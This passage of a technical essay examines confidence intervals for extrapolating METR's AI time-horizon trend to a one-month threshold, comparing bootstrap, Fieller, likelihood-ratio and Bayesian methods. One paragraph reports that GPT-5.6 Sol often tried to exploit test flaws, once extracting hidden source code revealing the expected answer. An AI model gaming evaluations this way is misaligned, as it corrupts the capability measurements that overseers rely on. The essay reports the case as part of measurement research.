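No forecaster holds those beliefs. Forecasters are interested in the threshold because it lies above every score in the data, so they already know that a rising trend has not crossed it within the period the data cover. The release dates are the dates when developers released the models that METR happened to measure, not a sample of dates on which a trend might reach a month. A forecaster with a prior view would centre it in the future. If it were centred on 2030, Muhammad's weighted average would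 move the seven-model estimate later, not earlier.

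## METR's one-month forecast: intervals from resampling

Forecasters who extend METR's trend to a month of work have mostly used resampling instead of a formula to calculate the interval. Thousands of times, they change the data at random, refit the line and record the date it reaches one month. The spread of these dates gives the interval. The sources of uncertainty it reflects depend on which part of the data the forecaster changes.

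### How METR arrived at mid-2029

Kwa and colleagues published their forecast in March 2025 and later revised the paper to include o3. They regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date by ordinary least squares and extended the line to 167 hours. To see how far errors in the data could move the crossing, they disturbed the data in several ways, 10,000 times for each:

- **Tasks:** draw a new set of tasks from the existing ones, with repeats allowed.
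- **Runs:** redraw the attempts at each task. Each model made about eight, and often succeeded on some and failed on others.
- **Models:** redraw the models that the line passes through.
- **Methods:** switch between ten combinations of settings for calculating the horizons, such as whether tasks from a large group of similar ones count for less.
- **Human times:** multiply each task's length by a random factor, about as variable as the times people actually took.

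The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The introduction to the current version of the paper puts the crossing between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but the closing discussion gives an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030. The discussion's range is probably the intended one, since only it is two years wide.

A two-year interval is narrow for a forecast four years ahead. Kwa and colleagues explain that it is narrow because their analysis assigns little probability to growth much slower than one doubling every eight months. They estimate a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Slopes in this range are well above zero, so the resampled trends rarely reach the threshold very late.

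The trend fitted to 2024 and 2025 alone gives earlier dates, with half the probability in late 2026 or 2027. Kwa and colleagues have little confidence in this forecast because only seven frontier models came out in that period. They also found that o3 lay significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), which they took as a possible sign of faster progress.

### What a new draw of tasks changes

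METR calculates its interval for the doubling time with a three-level bootstrap. It resamples task families (groups of similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes), then tasks within each family, then runs of each task. Each resample produces a new horizon for each model and a new trend line. Families are resampled first because a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so ten related tasks provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

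The models stay the same throughout, so the interval does not show how much the trend would change if developers had released other models.

Each resample uses the same set of tasks for all the models, so their errors are correlated. This is why Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any particular model.

METR's intervals for the horizons of the five 2025 models imply a standard error of about 0.46 doublings for each, yet the models scatter around their fitted line by only 0.31. If the errors were independent, the scatter would usually be at least as large as the errors. A shared error could explain the smaller scatter, because it moves all the points up or down together without changing the gaps between them, though with five points the small scatter could easily be luck. Because a shared error doesn't add to the scatter, the residual standard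 error cannot detect it, and the delta and Fieller intervals, which use that standard error, leave out shared task error.

When a threshold is distant, an error in the trend's level changes the crossing date much less than an error in its slope. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the trend takes about 4.8 years to rise from the 39-minute horizon of the model o1 to one month. Halving o1's horizon would delay the crossing by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

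Still, a new set of tasks can change the trend line's slope as well as its height. Harder short tasks mainly lower the horizons of weak models, which fail nearly all the long tasks anyway, and easier long tasks mainly raise the horizons of strong models, which already pass nearly all the short ones. Something like this happened when METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

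The old suite's interval for that doubling time was 129 to 211 days, so the new estimate only just falls inside it. METR points out that the interval describes what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, but about two-thirds of the tasks in the new suite came from the old one, some of them revised. Such a large shift in the estimate after replacing only some of the tasks suggests that the old interval was too narrow for the change METR made to the suite. Resampling draws only from tasks already in the suite, so it can't account for new tasks with a different distribution of difficulty, which METR thinks it added.

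Some of the error differs from model to model. METR also re-ran five models on the old tasks with new evaluation software. o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Errors in opposite directions do show up as scatter around the line, and they can change its slope.

### What a new draw of models changes

A more recent forecast resamples the AI models instead. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, ask whether organisations will start building their own software with AI rather than buying it. As part of their evidence, they extend METR's trend using data on models released up to April 2026. They fit one line to frontier models since 2023 and another to those since 2019, and resample the models 10,000 times. They describe the results as an extrapolation, not a forecast of what customers will do.

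| Trend fitted to | Work-week (40 hours) | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2023 | December 2026 | September 2027 | September 2028 |
| Models since 2019 | November 2027 | November 2028 | August 2030 |

On the trend since 2023, the 90% interval for reaching the work-month threshold runs from April 2027 (5th percentile) to February 2028 (95th percentile), a width of ten months. The trend since 2019 reaches the threshold in November 2028, nine months after the interval ends. Resampling the models within a chosen period doesn't account for uncertainty about which period to use, and here that choice moves the date by more than the width of the interval.

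The long-run trend crosses the threshold in November 2028, which is also more than half a year earlier than METR's estimate of mid-2029, although both trends start in 2019. The task suite had changed by then, but newer models with long horizons probably explain part of the difference.

Redrawing models shows how much the fitted line depends on which models are in the data, which is useful when a few of them have most of the influence on it. In the seven-model example, about 9% of resamples would contain neither version of GPT-4, and the slope would then depend entirely on the five models from 2025.

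But Malo and colleagues keep each model's measured horizon fixed, and they note that their interval omits the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. METR's task bootstrap gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, around an estimate of 131. In the seven-model example, the line takes 1,061 days to get from the average release date to the threshold. By a rough calculation, scaling that time in the same proportions would move the crossing about six months earlier or eight months later. That range is wider than the five months either way that Malo and colleagues get from resampling models, even allowing for theirs being a 90% interval. To include both sources of uncertainty, one would have to resample tasks and models together.

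Malo and colleagues also follow METR in excluding models with horizons above 16 hours, where the measurements are unreliable. This removed at least one model, released in April 2026, with an estimated horizon of 17.4 hours. The rule is sensible, but because it excludes models for scoring high, it may remove recent models above the trend while keeping those below it. This could flatten the fitted line slightly and make the forecast crossing date later.

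### Eight models above the earlier trend

Malo and colleagues also tested how well this kind of extrapolation would have worked in the past. They fitted a line to only the frontier models of 2023 and 2024 and compared it with the eight frontier models that METR measured afterwards. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. At the 129-day doubling time that Malo and colleagues report for models since 2023, that factor corresponds to almost eight months of progress.

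If the line had been right and the models had scattered around it independently, the chance of all eight landing above it would have been 1 in 256. But the predictions all come from the same line, so if its slope was too low, all eight were too low, and the test is better read as one clear failure than as eight. Malo and colleagues add that the selection of models, changes in the mix of tasks and measurement problems may have contributed.

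Even a single failure is informative, because resampling would have given little warning of it. A bootstrap of the 2023 and 2024 models assumes that later models follow the same trend. It can produce a steeper line by drawing a certain mix of those models, but it cannot represent a change of pace after the data end. The ten-month interval around September 2027 has the same limitation, and progress could slow down as well as speed up.

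### When some of the resampled lines slope downwards

The percentile bootstrap is the simplest way to turn resampled dates into an interval. It sorts the dates and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. Unlike the delta method, it gives an interval that extends further towards later dates than earlier ones without any correction.

The method works well as long as every resampled slope is safely positive. Another hand calculation, using the four models available in August 2025, illustrates what happens when some are not. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 equally likely ways to draw four models from these four with repeats allowed, few enough to work through them all.

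In 84 of the 256 resamples, only two different models appear, and the fitted line joins them. In 14 of those 84, the two models are o3 and Claude Opus 4. The line then slopes downwards, because Opus 4 came out five weeks after o3 and had a shorter horizon, 101 minutes against 121. Another 4 resamples consist of one model drawn four times, so no slope can be fitted.

The falling line reaches 167 hours in mid-November 2022 when extended backwards. The formula for the crossing date returns that date without any warning, even though GPT-4, released later, had a horizon of under four minutes. The 95% interval depends on how the forecaster treats the 14 falling lines. The table leaves out the 4 resamples with no slope.

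| Treatment of the 14 falling lines | 95% percentile interval |
|---|---|
| Keep the calculated date | mid-November 2022 to mid-September 2027 |
| Count as "never" | early March 2026, with no upper end |
| Discard | early March 2026 to mid-September 2027 |

The 14 falling lines make up 5.6% of the remaining 252 resamples, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end. A falling trend is evidence for a late crossing or none, so these lines belong at the late end. Keeping their calculated dates would put them at the early end and start the interval in 2022. Counting them as "never" puts them at the late end and removes the interval's upper limit. The resulting interval is similar to the Fieller set for the same models, which runs from late February 2026 onwards once the impossible early dates are dropped.

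Discarding the falling lines is the most tempting choice and the most misleading, because it gives a tidy interval of about 18 months from data that cannot establish at the 95% level that the trend is rising. An 80% interval can hide the problem even when the calculated dates are kept. It runs from early March 2026 to early September 2027, because the 14 dates in 2022 fall within the earliest tenth, which it cuts off.

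The interval's late end, September 2027, is an artifact of having so few models. The resamples produce only 19 different crossing dates. The slowest rising line has a slope of about 2.7 doublings a year, and no resample gives a slope between that and the falling line's. Fieller's 90% interval for the same data runs to August 2033.

Another version of the bootstrap keeps the release dates fixed and redraws only the residuals, adding them back to the fitted line. This prevents the falling lines here, but the interval is too narrow, and the latest crossing it can produce is mid-May 2028. It is too narrow because fitting pulls the line towards the points, which makes the residuals smaller than the true errors, and because the percentiles don't account for how poorly four points determine the size of those errors. That second problem is why the critical t-value is 4.30 and not 1.96. With normal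 errors, the interval for the slope would be about a third as wide as the usual t-interval with four models, about two-thirds as wide with seven, and about four-fifths as wide with twelve.

None of this undermines METR's mid-2029 estimate, because a trend fitted from 2019 onwards has a slope far from zero. It matters more for trends fitted to a year or two of recent models, which forecasters use when they suspect the pace has changed.

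### Resampling the test instead of the date

Hwang found that the usual resampling intervals have low coverage in problems of this kind. He proposed resampling Fieller's test statistic instead of the crossing date. For each resample, the forecaster measures how many standard errors the refitted line is from the threshold at the originally estimated date. The 95th percentile of these distances then replaces the critical t-value in Fieller's method.

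Hwang's intervals improve on Fieller's when the errors are not normal. He showed that his are then "second order correct", while Fieller's are only first-order correct, so the error in coverage shrinks faster as the data accumulate. Hall (1989) proved a similar result for the slope of a regression line in *Unusual Properties of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals in Regression Problems*. Resampling the slope's t-statistic gives two-sided intervals whose coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/n², against 1/n in most other problems. A forecaster can therefore bootstrap the slope that way and take reciprocals of the interval's endpoints to get an interval for the doubling time. The advantage does not carry over to a bootstrap of the crossing date, which is calculated by dividing by the slope.

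Four models are too few for Hwang's method as well. In the 84 resamples with only two different models, the line fits perfectly and its standard error is zero, so the distance in standard errors is infinite. These are about a third of all resamples, far more than 5%, so there is no finite critical value and the interval includes every date. That result is less misleading than September 2027, though it isn't useful.

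Von Luxburg and Franz reject bootstrapping the ratio itself because the resulting interval is always finite. They support Hwang's approach, but only with the same critical value in both directions. When the two tails had separate critical values, about 20 of 1,000 simulated confidence sets were unbounded on only one side, which they consider implausible.

They also propose a bootstrap that makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the errors. For a crossing date, it would produce 97.5% intervals for the slope and for the gap between the average score and the threshold. The confidence set would then contain every waiting time that a pair of values from the two intervals could produce. If the slope's interval includes zero, the waiting time has no upper limit. Each interval misses the true value at most 2.5% of the time, so the chance that at least one misses is at most 5%, and the set's coverage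 is at least 95% and usually higher.

The drawback of this construction is a wider interval. With ordinary t-intervals instead of bootstrapped ones, it gives December 2026 to May 2029 for the seven models, about 60% longer than Fieller's interval of March 2027 to October 2028.

Von Luxburg and Franz compared the three methods in simulations with a stated level of 90%. With normal errors, Fieller's coverage was slightly above 90%, Hwang's was slightly below, and their own method's was higher than necessary. When the errors had tails so heavy that their variance was infinite, Fieller's and Hwang's coverage fell below 20%, while their own method's stayed above 70% if it used a bootstrap designed for such tails. They recommend Fieller's method unless the data have tails this heavy. Nothing suggests that horizons on a log scale do, although such tails would be hard to detect from a handful of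 models.

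## The time horizon of a single model is itself a crossing point

METR estimates a model's time horizon by recording its passes and failures on tasks of different lengths, fitting a curve of success against length, and solving for the length at which the curve is at 50%. Each point used in the trend lines so far is therefore an estimate from an inverse regression, with task length in place of the date. Its confidence interval can be wide or have no upper limit for the same reasons as the interval for a crossing date.

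### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR's standard model says that the logit of the success rate falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the task length rises. If a task takes people t minutes and the model succeeds with probability p,

logit(p) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here α measures the model's ability and β is the drop in the logit each time tasks double in length. At a success rate of 50% the logit is zero, so

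log₂(50% horizon) = α / β

This is a ratio of two estimates, an intercept over a slope. For any other success rate p, the horizon is

log₂(p horizon) = (α − logit(p)) / β

In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR writes the same formula as h·(1/p − 1)^(1/k), where h is the 50% horizon and k is the slope per unit of natural logarithm. The 80% horizon is then h·(1/4)^(1/k).

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours, and METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Together these give a β of 0.41 logits per doubling of task length. With a slope this shallow, the predicted success rate falls only from 50% to 40% between 12-hour and 24-hour tasks, so misjudging the success rate on such tasks by ten percentage points moves the horizon by a factor of about two. At 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the suite, the predicted success rate is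 still 37%.

The 50% and 80% horizons are not separate measurements, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. In a January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, METR points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on its hardest tasks, because the whole curve becomes shallower.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a definition that doesn't depend on the logistic curve. They write p_j(t) for the average success rate of model j on tasks of length t drawn from some distribution of tasks. The q horizon is the inverse of that function at q:

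q horizon of model j = p_j⁻¹(q)

The curve of success against task length can be inverted to give a time horizon only if success falls steadily as tasks get longer. The time horizon depends as much on the chosen distribution of tasks as on the model. The estimate doesn't use release dates, so the exponential trend over time is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

### The median effective dose

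Drug researchers have solved this equation for decades. They give groups of animals or patients different doses, record how many respond, fit a logistic or similar curve of response against log dose, and solve for the dose at which half respond. *Dose-Response Analysis Using R* calls this dose, the median effective dose or ED50, the most prominent example of a quantity obtained by inverse regression. When the response is death, it is called the median lethal dose, or LD50. For a model's time horizon, task length corresponds to the dose and the model's failure corresponds to the response.

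Three methods are commonly used to compute the interval. The delta method works as it does for dates. Fieller's method keeps every dose at which the fitted curve does not differ significantly from 50%. The likelihood-ratio method refits the curve for each candidate dose so that it passes through 50% at that dose, and keeps the dose if this curve fits the data almost as well as the unconstrained one. It follows the shape of the likelihood, whereas Fieller's method treats the estimated intercept and slope as normally distributed.

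*Fiducial Generalized Confidence Interval for Median Lethal Dose (LD50)* (E, Hannig and Iyer, 2009) compares the three on small data sets that Williams devised in 1986. Each data set has five animals at each of five doses, from −2 to 2 on a log scale. The table gives four of the data sets, with 95% limits.

| Deaths at the five doses | Estimated LD50 | Delta | Fieller | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
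| 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | −0.61 | −1.66 to 0.44 | −3.36 to 0.75 | −2.63 to 0.49 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4, 4 | −0.46 | −1.86 to 0.95 | every dose | −11.59 to 1.65 |
| 2, 2, 4, 3, 5 | −1.02 | −2.49 to 0.45 | below 0.59 or above 62.76 | −12.34 to 0.33 |
| 3, 2, 3, 4, 5 | −1.45 | −3.33 to 0.44 | below 0.16 or above 6.42 | below 0.01 or above 24.80 |

The first two rows differ only in whether one animal survived the highest dose. Its survival expands Fieller's set from a bounded interval to every possible dose, but makes the delta interval only about a third longer. Such sets are rare in a long extrapolation, but they are a real possibility here because the 50% point lies among the doses tested.

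The likelihood-ratio interval stays finite in two cases where Fieller's does not, though a limit of −12 is hardly more useful than an infinite one when the tested range is −2 to 2. The likelihood-ratio set is also unbounded when the test can't rule out a flat curve, as in the last row.

E and colleagues also simulated 1,000 experiments for each of 18 combinations of design and group size. In the design with the shallowest curve relative to its doses, with six animals per dose, the slope was not significant in 122 of the 1,000 experiments by the usual test and in 96 by the likelihood-ratio test. With 20 animals per dose, the slope was significant by both tests in every experiment. When the curve is very steep, there may be at most one dose at which some animals die and others survive, and then the best-fitting slope can't be calculated. This happened in 260 of the 1,000 experiments in another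 design with six animals per dose.

They prefer a fourth method, the fiducial interval, which is always finite and had close to the stated coverage in most of the simulations. But they counted Fieller's and the likelihood-ratio sets as misses whenever these were unbounded, even though such sets usually contain the true dose, and this makes the two older methods look worse than they are. Dufour's theorem also applies to the fiducial interval, as it does to any interval that is always bounded, so good coverage in 18 settings doesn't guarantee good coverage at shallower slopes. When they left out the problem cases, Fieller's intervals covered the true dose more often than stated, while the delta and likelihood-ratio intervals sometimes covered it less often. Sitter and Wu (1993), in *On the Accuracy of Fieller Intervals for Binary Response Data*, also found Fieller's intervals generally better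 than delta intervals for the median dose.

Researchers still often prefer the delta interval. In *Effective doses of propofol and oliceridine fumarate for painless hysteroscopy* (October 2026), Chen, Shao and colleagues published all three intervals for the ED95 of the anaesthetic propofol, the dose that works for 95% of patients. They used data from 28 patients.

| Dose (mg/kg) | Estimate | Delta | Fieller | Likelihood ratio |
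|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED50 | 1.818 | 1.696–1.940 | 1.296–2.063 | 1.598–1.994 |
| ED95 | 2.223 | 1.840–2.605 | 2.015–8.305 | 2.017–2.803 |

They recommend the delta interval and note that Fieller's becomes extremely wide when g is close to 1. Here g was 0.884, so the slope was barely significant. The Fieller limits imply that the data determine the fitted line best at about 1.84 mg/kg. The intervals stretch away from that dose, downwards for the ED50, which lies just below it, and upwards for the ED95, which lies above it. For the ED95, Fieller's method and the likelihood ratio both give a lower limit of about 2.02, while the delta method gives 1.84, almost the same as the estimated ED50. The likelihood-ratio interval looks like the best of the three for these data because it is lopsided in the right direction without extending to 8.3, though 28 patients are too few to be sure.

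METR can't treat repeated attempts at a task as independent, as toxicologists usually can with their animals, because a model that solves a task once tends to solve it again. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task would be all passes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%. Counting eight attempts as eight independent observations would make any of these intervals much too narrow, which is a good reason for METR to resample whole families of tasks instead.

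### Why the upper end moves so far

METR's published intervals for its strongest models show this effect in practice. The last two columns give the factor between the estimate and each end of the interval.

| Measurement | Estimate (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Factor up | Factor down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, old suite | 4.8 | 1.8–21 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, new suite | 5.3 | 2.8–12 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
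| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 | 8.5–55 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 | 5–40 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating discarded | 71 | 13–11,400 | 161 | 5.5 |

The factors for Mythos Preview are measured from 16 hours. METR's usual rule of thumb is a factor of about two in each direction, and the new-suite interval for Opus 4.5 is close to that. The other intervals extend well beyond a factor of two on the upper side. Even on a log scale, every interval extends further upwards than downwards, as expected for a ratio with an uncertain denominator.

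A calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 shows this effect of the slope. Suppose we know from the data that the model succeeds on 80% of 70-minute tasks, and are uncertain only about how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

| Slope compared with the estimate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% steeper | 5.5 hours |
| 25% steeper | 7.5 hours |
| As estimated | 12 hours |
| 25% shallower | 26 hours |
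| 50% shallower | 123 hours |

A 50% error in the slope cuts the horizon to less than half in one direction and multiplies it by ten in the other. Dividing by the slope stretches the interval on the log scale, and converting back to hours stretches it again.

Only long tasks that the model often fails can rule out the shallow curves, and the suite has few of them. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Even in the new suite, a handful of tasks can change the estimate a lot. Leaving out the public tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, and METR traced nearly all of that drop to the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a collection of long research-engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of those five tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never completed successfully.

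Short tasks also affect the upper end. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but models sometimes fail them. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the model's actual rate is 90%, the likelihood drops sharply, so the whole fitted curve becomes shallower, which raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this by changing every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Because a strictly better record can produce a shorter 50% horizon, comparisons of two strong models by this number call for caution.

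The time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how its attempts to exploit flaws in the tests are scored. In its June 2026 post on the model, METR (2026) reports that Sol made such attempts more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts these attempts as failures, which gives 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that carry the most information, and the upper limit of the interval rises to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of work at 167 hours a month. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and none of the intervals includes the uncertainty about how to score the attempts.

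The direct remedy is to add more long tasks. In November 2026, METR published a new round of evaluations, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

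### A penalty on the denominator

The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 concerned this same slope. Its software maximised ten times the log-likelihood minus the square of the slope, and the second term pulled every slope towards zero. Statisticians often add such penalties to keep estimates from becoming extreme, but here the penalty applied to the slope, which the horizon formula divides by.

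A smaller denominator pushes a crossing point away from the middle of the data. The penalty therefore raised the 50% horizon for strong models, whose horizons lie towards the long end of the suite. It tended to lower the horizon for weak models and changed little for those in between. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Since the weak models are mostly old and the strong ones new, the penalty must also have made the trend line slightly steeper and its crossing dates earlier.

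The same note tries about a dozen other ways of estimating a horizon from passes and failures. Some cap the success rate at 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Others use curves with thicker tails, minimise squared errors instead of maximising the likelihood, or drop the formula and smooth the success rates directly. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Other models generally varied less, because their horizons are further from the suite's longest tasks. Most of the alternatives gave recent models a 50% horizon up to 35% shorter than the standard method did, though nearly always within the published interval.

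### One slope for every model

One of those alternatives gives each model its own ability α but makes all models share one slope β. METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the remaining tasks, and predicting the results on the omitted family. The shared slope gave the best predictions on both of METR's error measures.

Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 models and the 228 tasks, using four measures of error and three ways of weighting the tasks. The shared slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was one of the three combinations that test the 50% horizon directly, so the evidence for the shared slope is slightly weaker for that horizon than the overall result of 11 out of 12 suggests.

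Making the models share a slope improves the predictions, even though their true slopes surely differ a little, because a single model gives poor information about its own slope. A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, so its failures are concentrated in a few long ones. A weak model fails nearly all the long tasks, so its successes are concentrated in a few short ones. With a shared slope, weak models provide evidence of how success falls off among short tasks, strong models provide it for long tasks, and all of that evidence is used to estimate one denominator. The slope's standard error becomes small compared with the slope, g falls towards zero, and the remaining uncertainty is mostly in the numerator, the model's ability. Sharing a slope does introduce some bias for any model whose true slope is unusual.

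For Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply that the shared slope is about 40% steeper than the model's own, and using it lowers the horizon from 12 hours to a little over eight. The shared slope also makes the horizon less sensitive to errors in the task lengths. METR's rough correction for those errors lowered the model's 50% horizon by 36% with separate slopes but by only 6% with the shared slope. The two corrected horizons were almost equal, at 7 hours 38 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. METR warns against reading much into the exact values.

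An error in the shared slope would affect all the models together. If the slope were too shallow, strong models' horizons would all be too long and weak models' too short, just as under the penalty. The points would still lie close to a straight line, but the line would be too steep, and the scatter around it would not reveal the error.

### A bend in the scale between two and thirty minutes

Sharing a slope still assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian drop that assumption. They replace the logarithm of task length with a smooth rising curve f, a spline, which is the same for all models:

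logit(p) = α_j − β·f(log₂ t)

Their curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are only slightly harder for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both steps multiply the horizon by ten and look identical on METR's chart.

Finding the horizon means inverting f, so the horizon's sensitivity to a small change in ability is one divided by the local slope, which is β times the slope of f. Where f is nearly flat, this denominator is again small, and a slight improvement in ability moves the horizon a long way. According to its January note, METR had considered a spline but had too few tasks to fit several more parameters to each model. A shared spline avoids much of that difficulty because it is fitted to data from all the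 models.

In a fuller version, Nguyen and Fithian also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and account for similarities among tasks in the same family and among repeated attempts. Judged by point estimates, both versions beat the shared-slope straight line on all 12 combinations. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The three fits nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the spline does little about the open upper end of recent intervals, but it moves the earlier points in a trend that starts in 2023.

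Nguyen and Fithian also found that, after a simple rescaling, their estimates of each model's ability α reproduce METR's log horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), while the horizons from their own model do not match METR's. This suggests that METR's trend may be a trend in general ability on the suite, converted into hours by a roughly linear scale. Actual tasks support that conversion only up to 30 hours, whereas the one-month threshold is 167 hours, and they see no reason to expect the relationship to stay linear for longer tasks. If f flattens beyond 30 hours, a steady rise in ability would reach the one-month threshold sooner than the straight line implies, and if f steepens, it would reach it later. A forecast for that threshold therefore extrapolates in both time and task length, but the usual interval covers only the extrapolation in time.

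### Uneven errors in the trend line

Ordinary least squares gives every horizon the same weight and treats it as exact. Errors in the horizons enter the calculation only through the scatter around the line, which reflects only the part of the error that differs between models. The table shows the earlier lines refitted with Claude Opus 4.5 moved to each end of its 95% interval and the other models unchanged (another illustration worked by hand).

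| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Crossing date, seven models | Crossing date, five models |
|---|---|---|
| 170 minutes | mid-January 2028 | late September 2028 |
| 320 minutes (estimate) | late October 2027 | mid-June 2027 |
| 729 minutes | late July 2027 | early October 2026 |

With seven models, the date moves by about three months either way. With five, the possible dates span nearly two years, because Opus 4.5 is the latest of the five and has the most influence on the slope. These are upper estimates of the effect, because the models share much of the error in their horizons.

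Weighting each model by the precision of its horizon would discount the evidence about the current pace, because the newest models have some of the widest intervals. That pace is what a forecaster who drops the older models wants to know. Weighting also doesn't correct bias. The known biases, from the slope penalty, failures on trivial tasks and overestimated task lengths, all tend to lengthen the horizons of the strongest models. They therefore make the fitted slope too steep, whereas random errors in the last few points would only make it less certain.

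ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human task times through to the horizons and then to the doubling time. The intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. Counting people's failed attempts as evidence about task length raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense if the errors affect all models about equally, since increases of 28% and 47% differ by only a fifth of a doubling. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the doubling time.

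An analysis that carries errors from one stage to the next still assumes a particular shape for the success curve at the first stage. Jonas Moss instead fitted the success curves and the trend together in a single Bayesian model.

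## A Bayesian reanalysis: crossing dates that depend on the curve

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, jointly estimates the difficulty of every task, the ability of every AI model and the trend in ability over time. This carries the uncertainty about the horizons over to the trend without a bootstrap. Moss also fits several shapes of trend to the same data, which shows how much the crossing date depends on the shape.

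### Abilities, difficulties and dates

The model comes from educational testing, where it is called item response theory. A student has an ability, and an exam question has a difficulty and a discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. Moss treats AI models as the students and METR's tasks as the questions. An AI model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty d and discrimination a with probability p, where

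logit(p) = a·(θ − d)

Difficulty rises with the time t that the task takes people, and ability changes with the release date x:

d = c + k·log₂(t) + the task's own deviation

θ = f(x) + the AI model's own deviation

The deviations account for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length and differences in ability between models released on the same day. Moss estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times longer.

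The trend reaches a 50% horizon of t on the date when f(x) = c + k·log₂(t). If f is a straight line, m + r·x, that date is

(c + k·log₂(t) − m) / r

This is again a ratio with the slope r in the denominator, but a Bayesian analysis needs no special theory for ratios. It combines a prior with the data to get an updated distribution, the posterior. Software draws thousands of complete sets of parameter values from the posterior. Each set describes one possible trend, which the forecaster can solve for its crossing date. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those dates are the ends of a 95% credible interval. The procedure is the same for a curved trend, for which Fieller's formula does not work.

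### The same past and different futures

Moss tried four main shapes for f. A linear f means the horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic one accelerates, the power law can accelerate or slow down, and the saturating one levels off at a ceiling. Moss fitted all four to results from METR's January 2026 task suite for models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

| Curve | One month, mean | One month, 95% interval | 125 years, mean | 125 years, 95% interval |
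|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |

The table has no row for the saturating curve because that curve almost never reaches either threshold. Moss links the 125-year threshold to the automated coder in forecasts by the group AI Futures. This threshold is 1,500 times the one-month threshold, or 10.6 more doublings. The linear and quadratic mean crossing dates are ten months apart at the one-month threshold and 31 months apart at the 125-year threshold. At the longer threshold, the linear interval begins a year and a half after the quadratic mean.

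Moss's month appears to be a calendar month, not the 167 working hours used by METR. In his linear model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 21 minutes when it came out in February 2025, and the trend reaches one month at 80% success in February 2029. At his doubling time of 4.3 months, those four years contain about 11 doublings, which turn 21 minutes into roughly 800 hours, close to the 730 hours in a calendar month. Lowering the threshold to 167 hours would bring the linear crossing forward by about nine months, to around December 2027, close to the seven-model line's crossing in late October 2027.

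The four curves fit the existing results about equally well. Moss found that their leave-one-out scores, which measure how well a model predicts each result from all the others, differed by at most about six points. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.067 for every curve.

This is a weak test of the curves. When the score leaves out one result, an AI model's ability can still be estimated from its results on all the other tasks, so the trend over time contributes little to the prediction. A harder test would leave out all results from the latest AI models and predict their abilities from the earlier ones.

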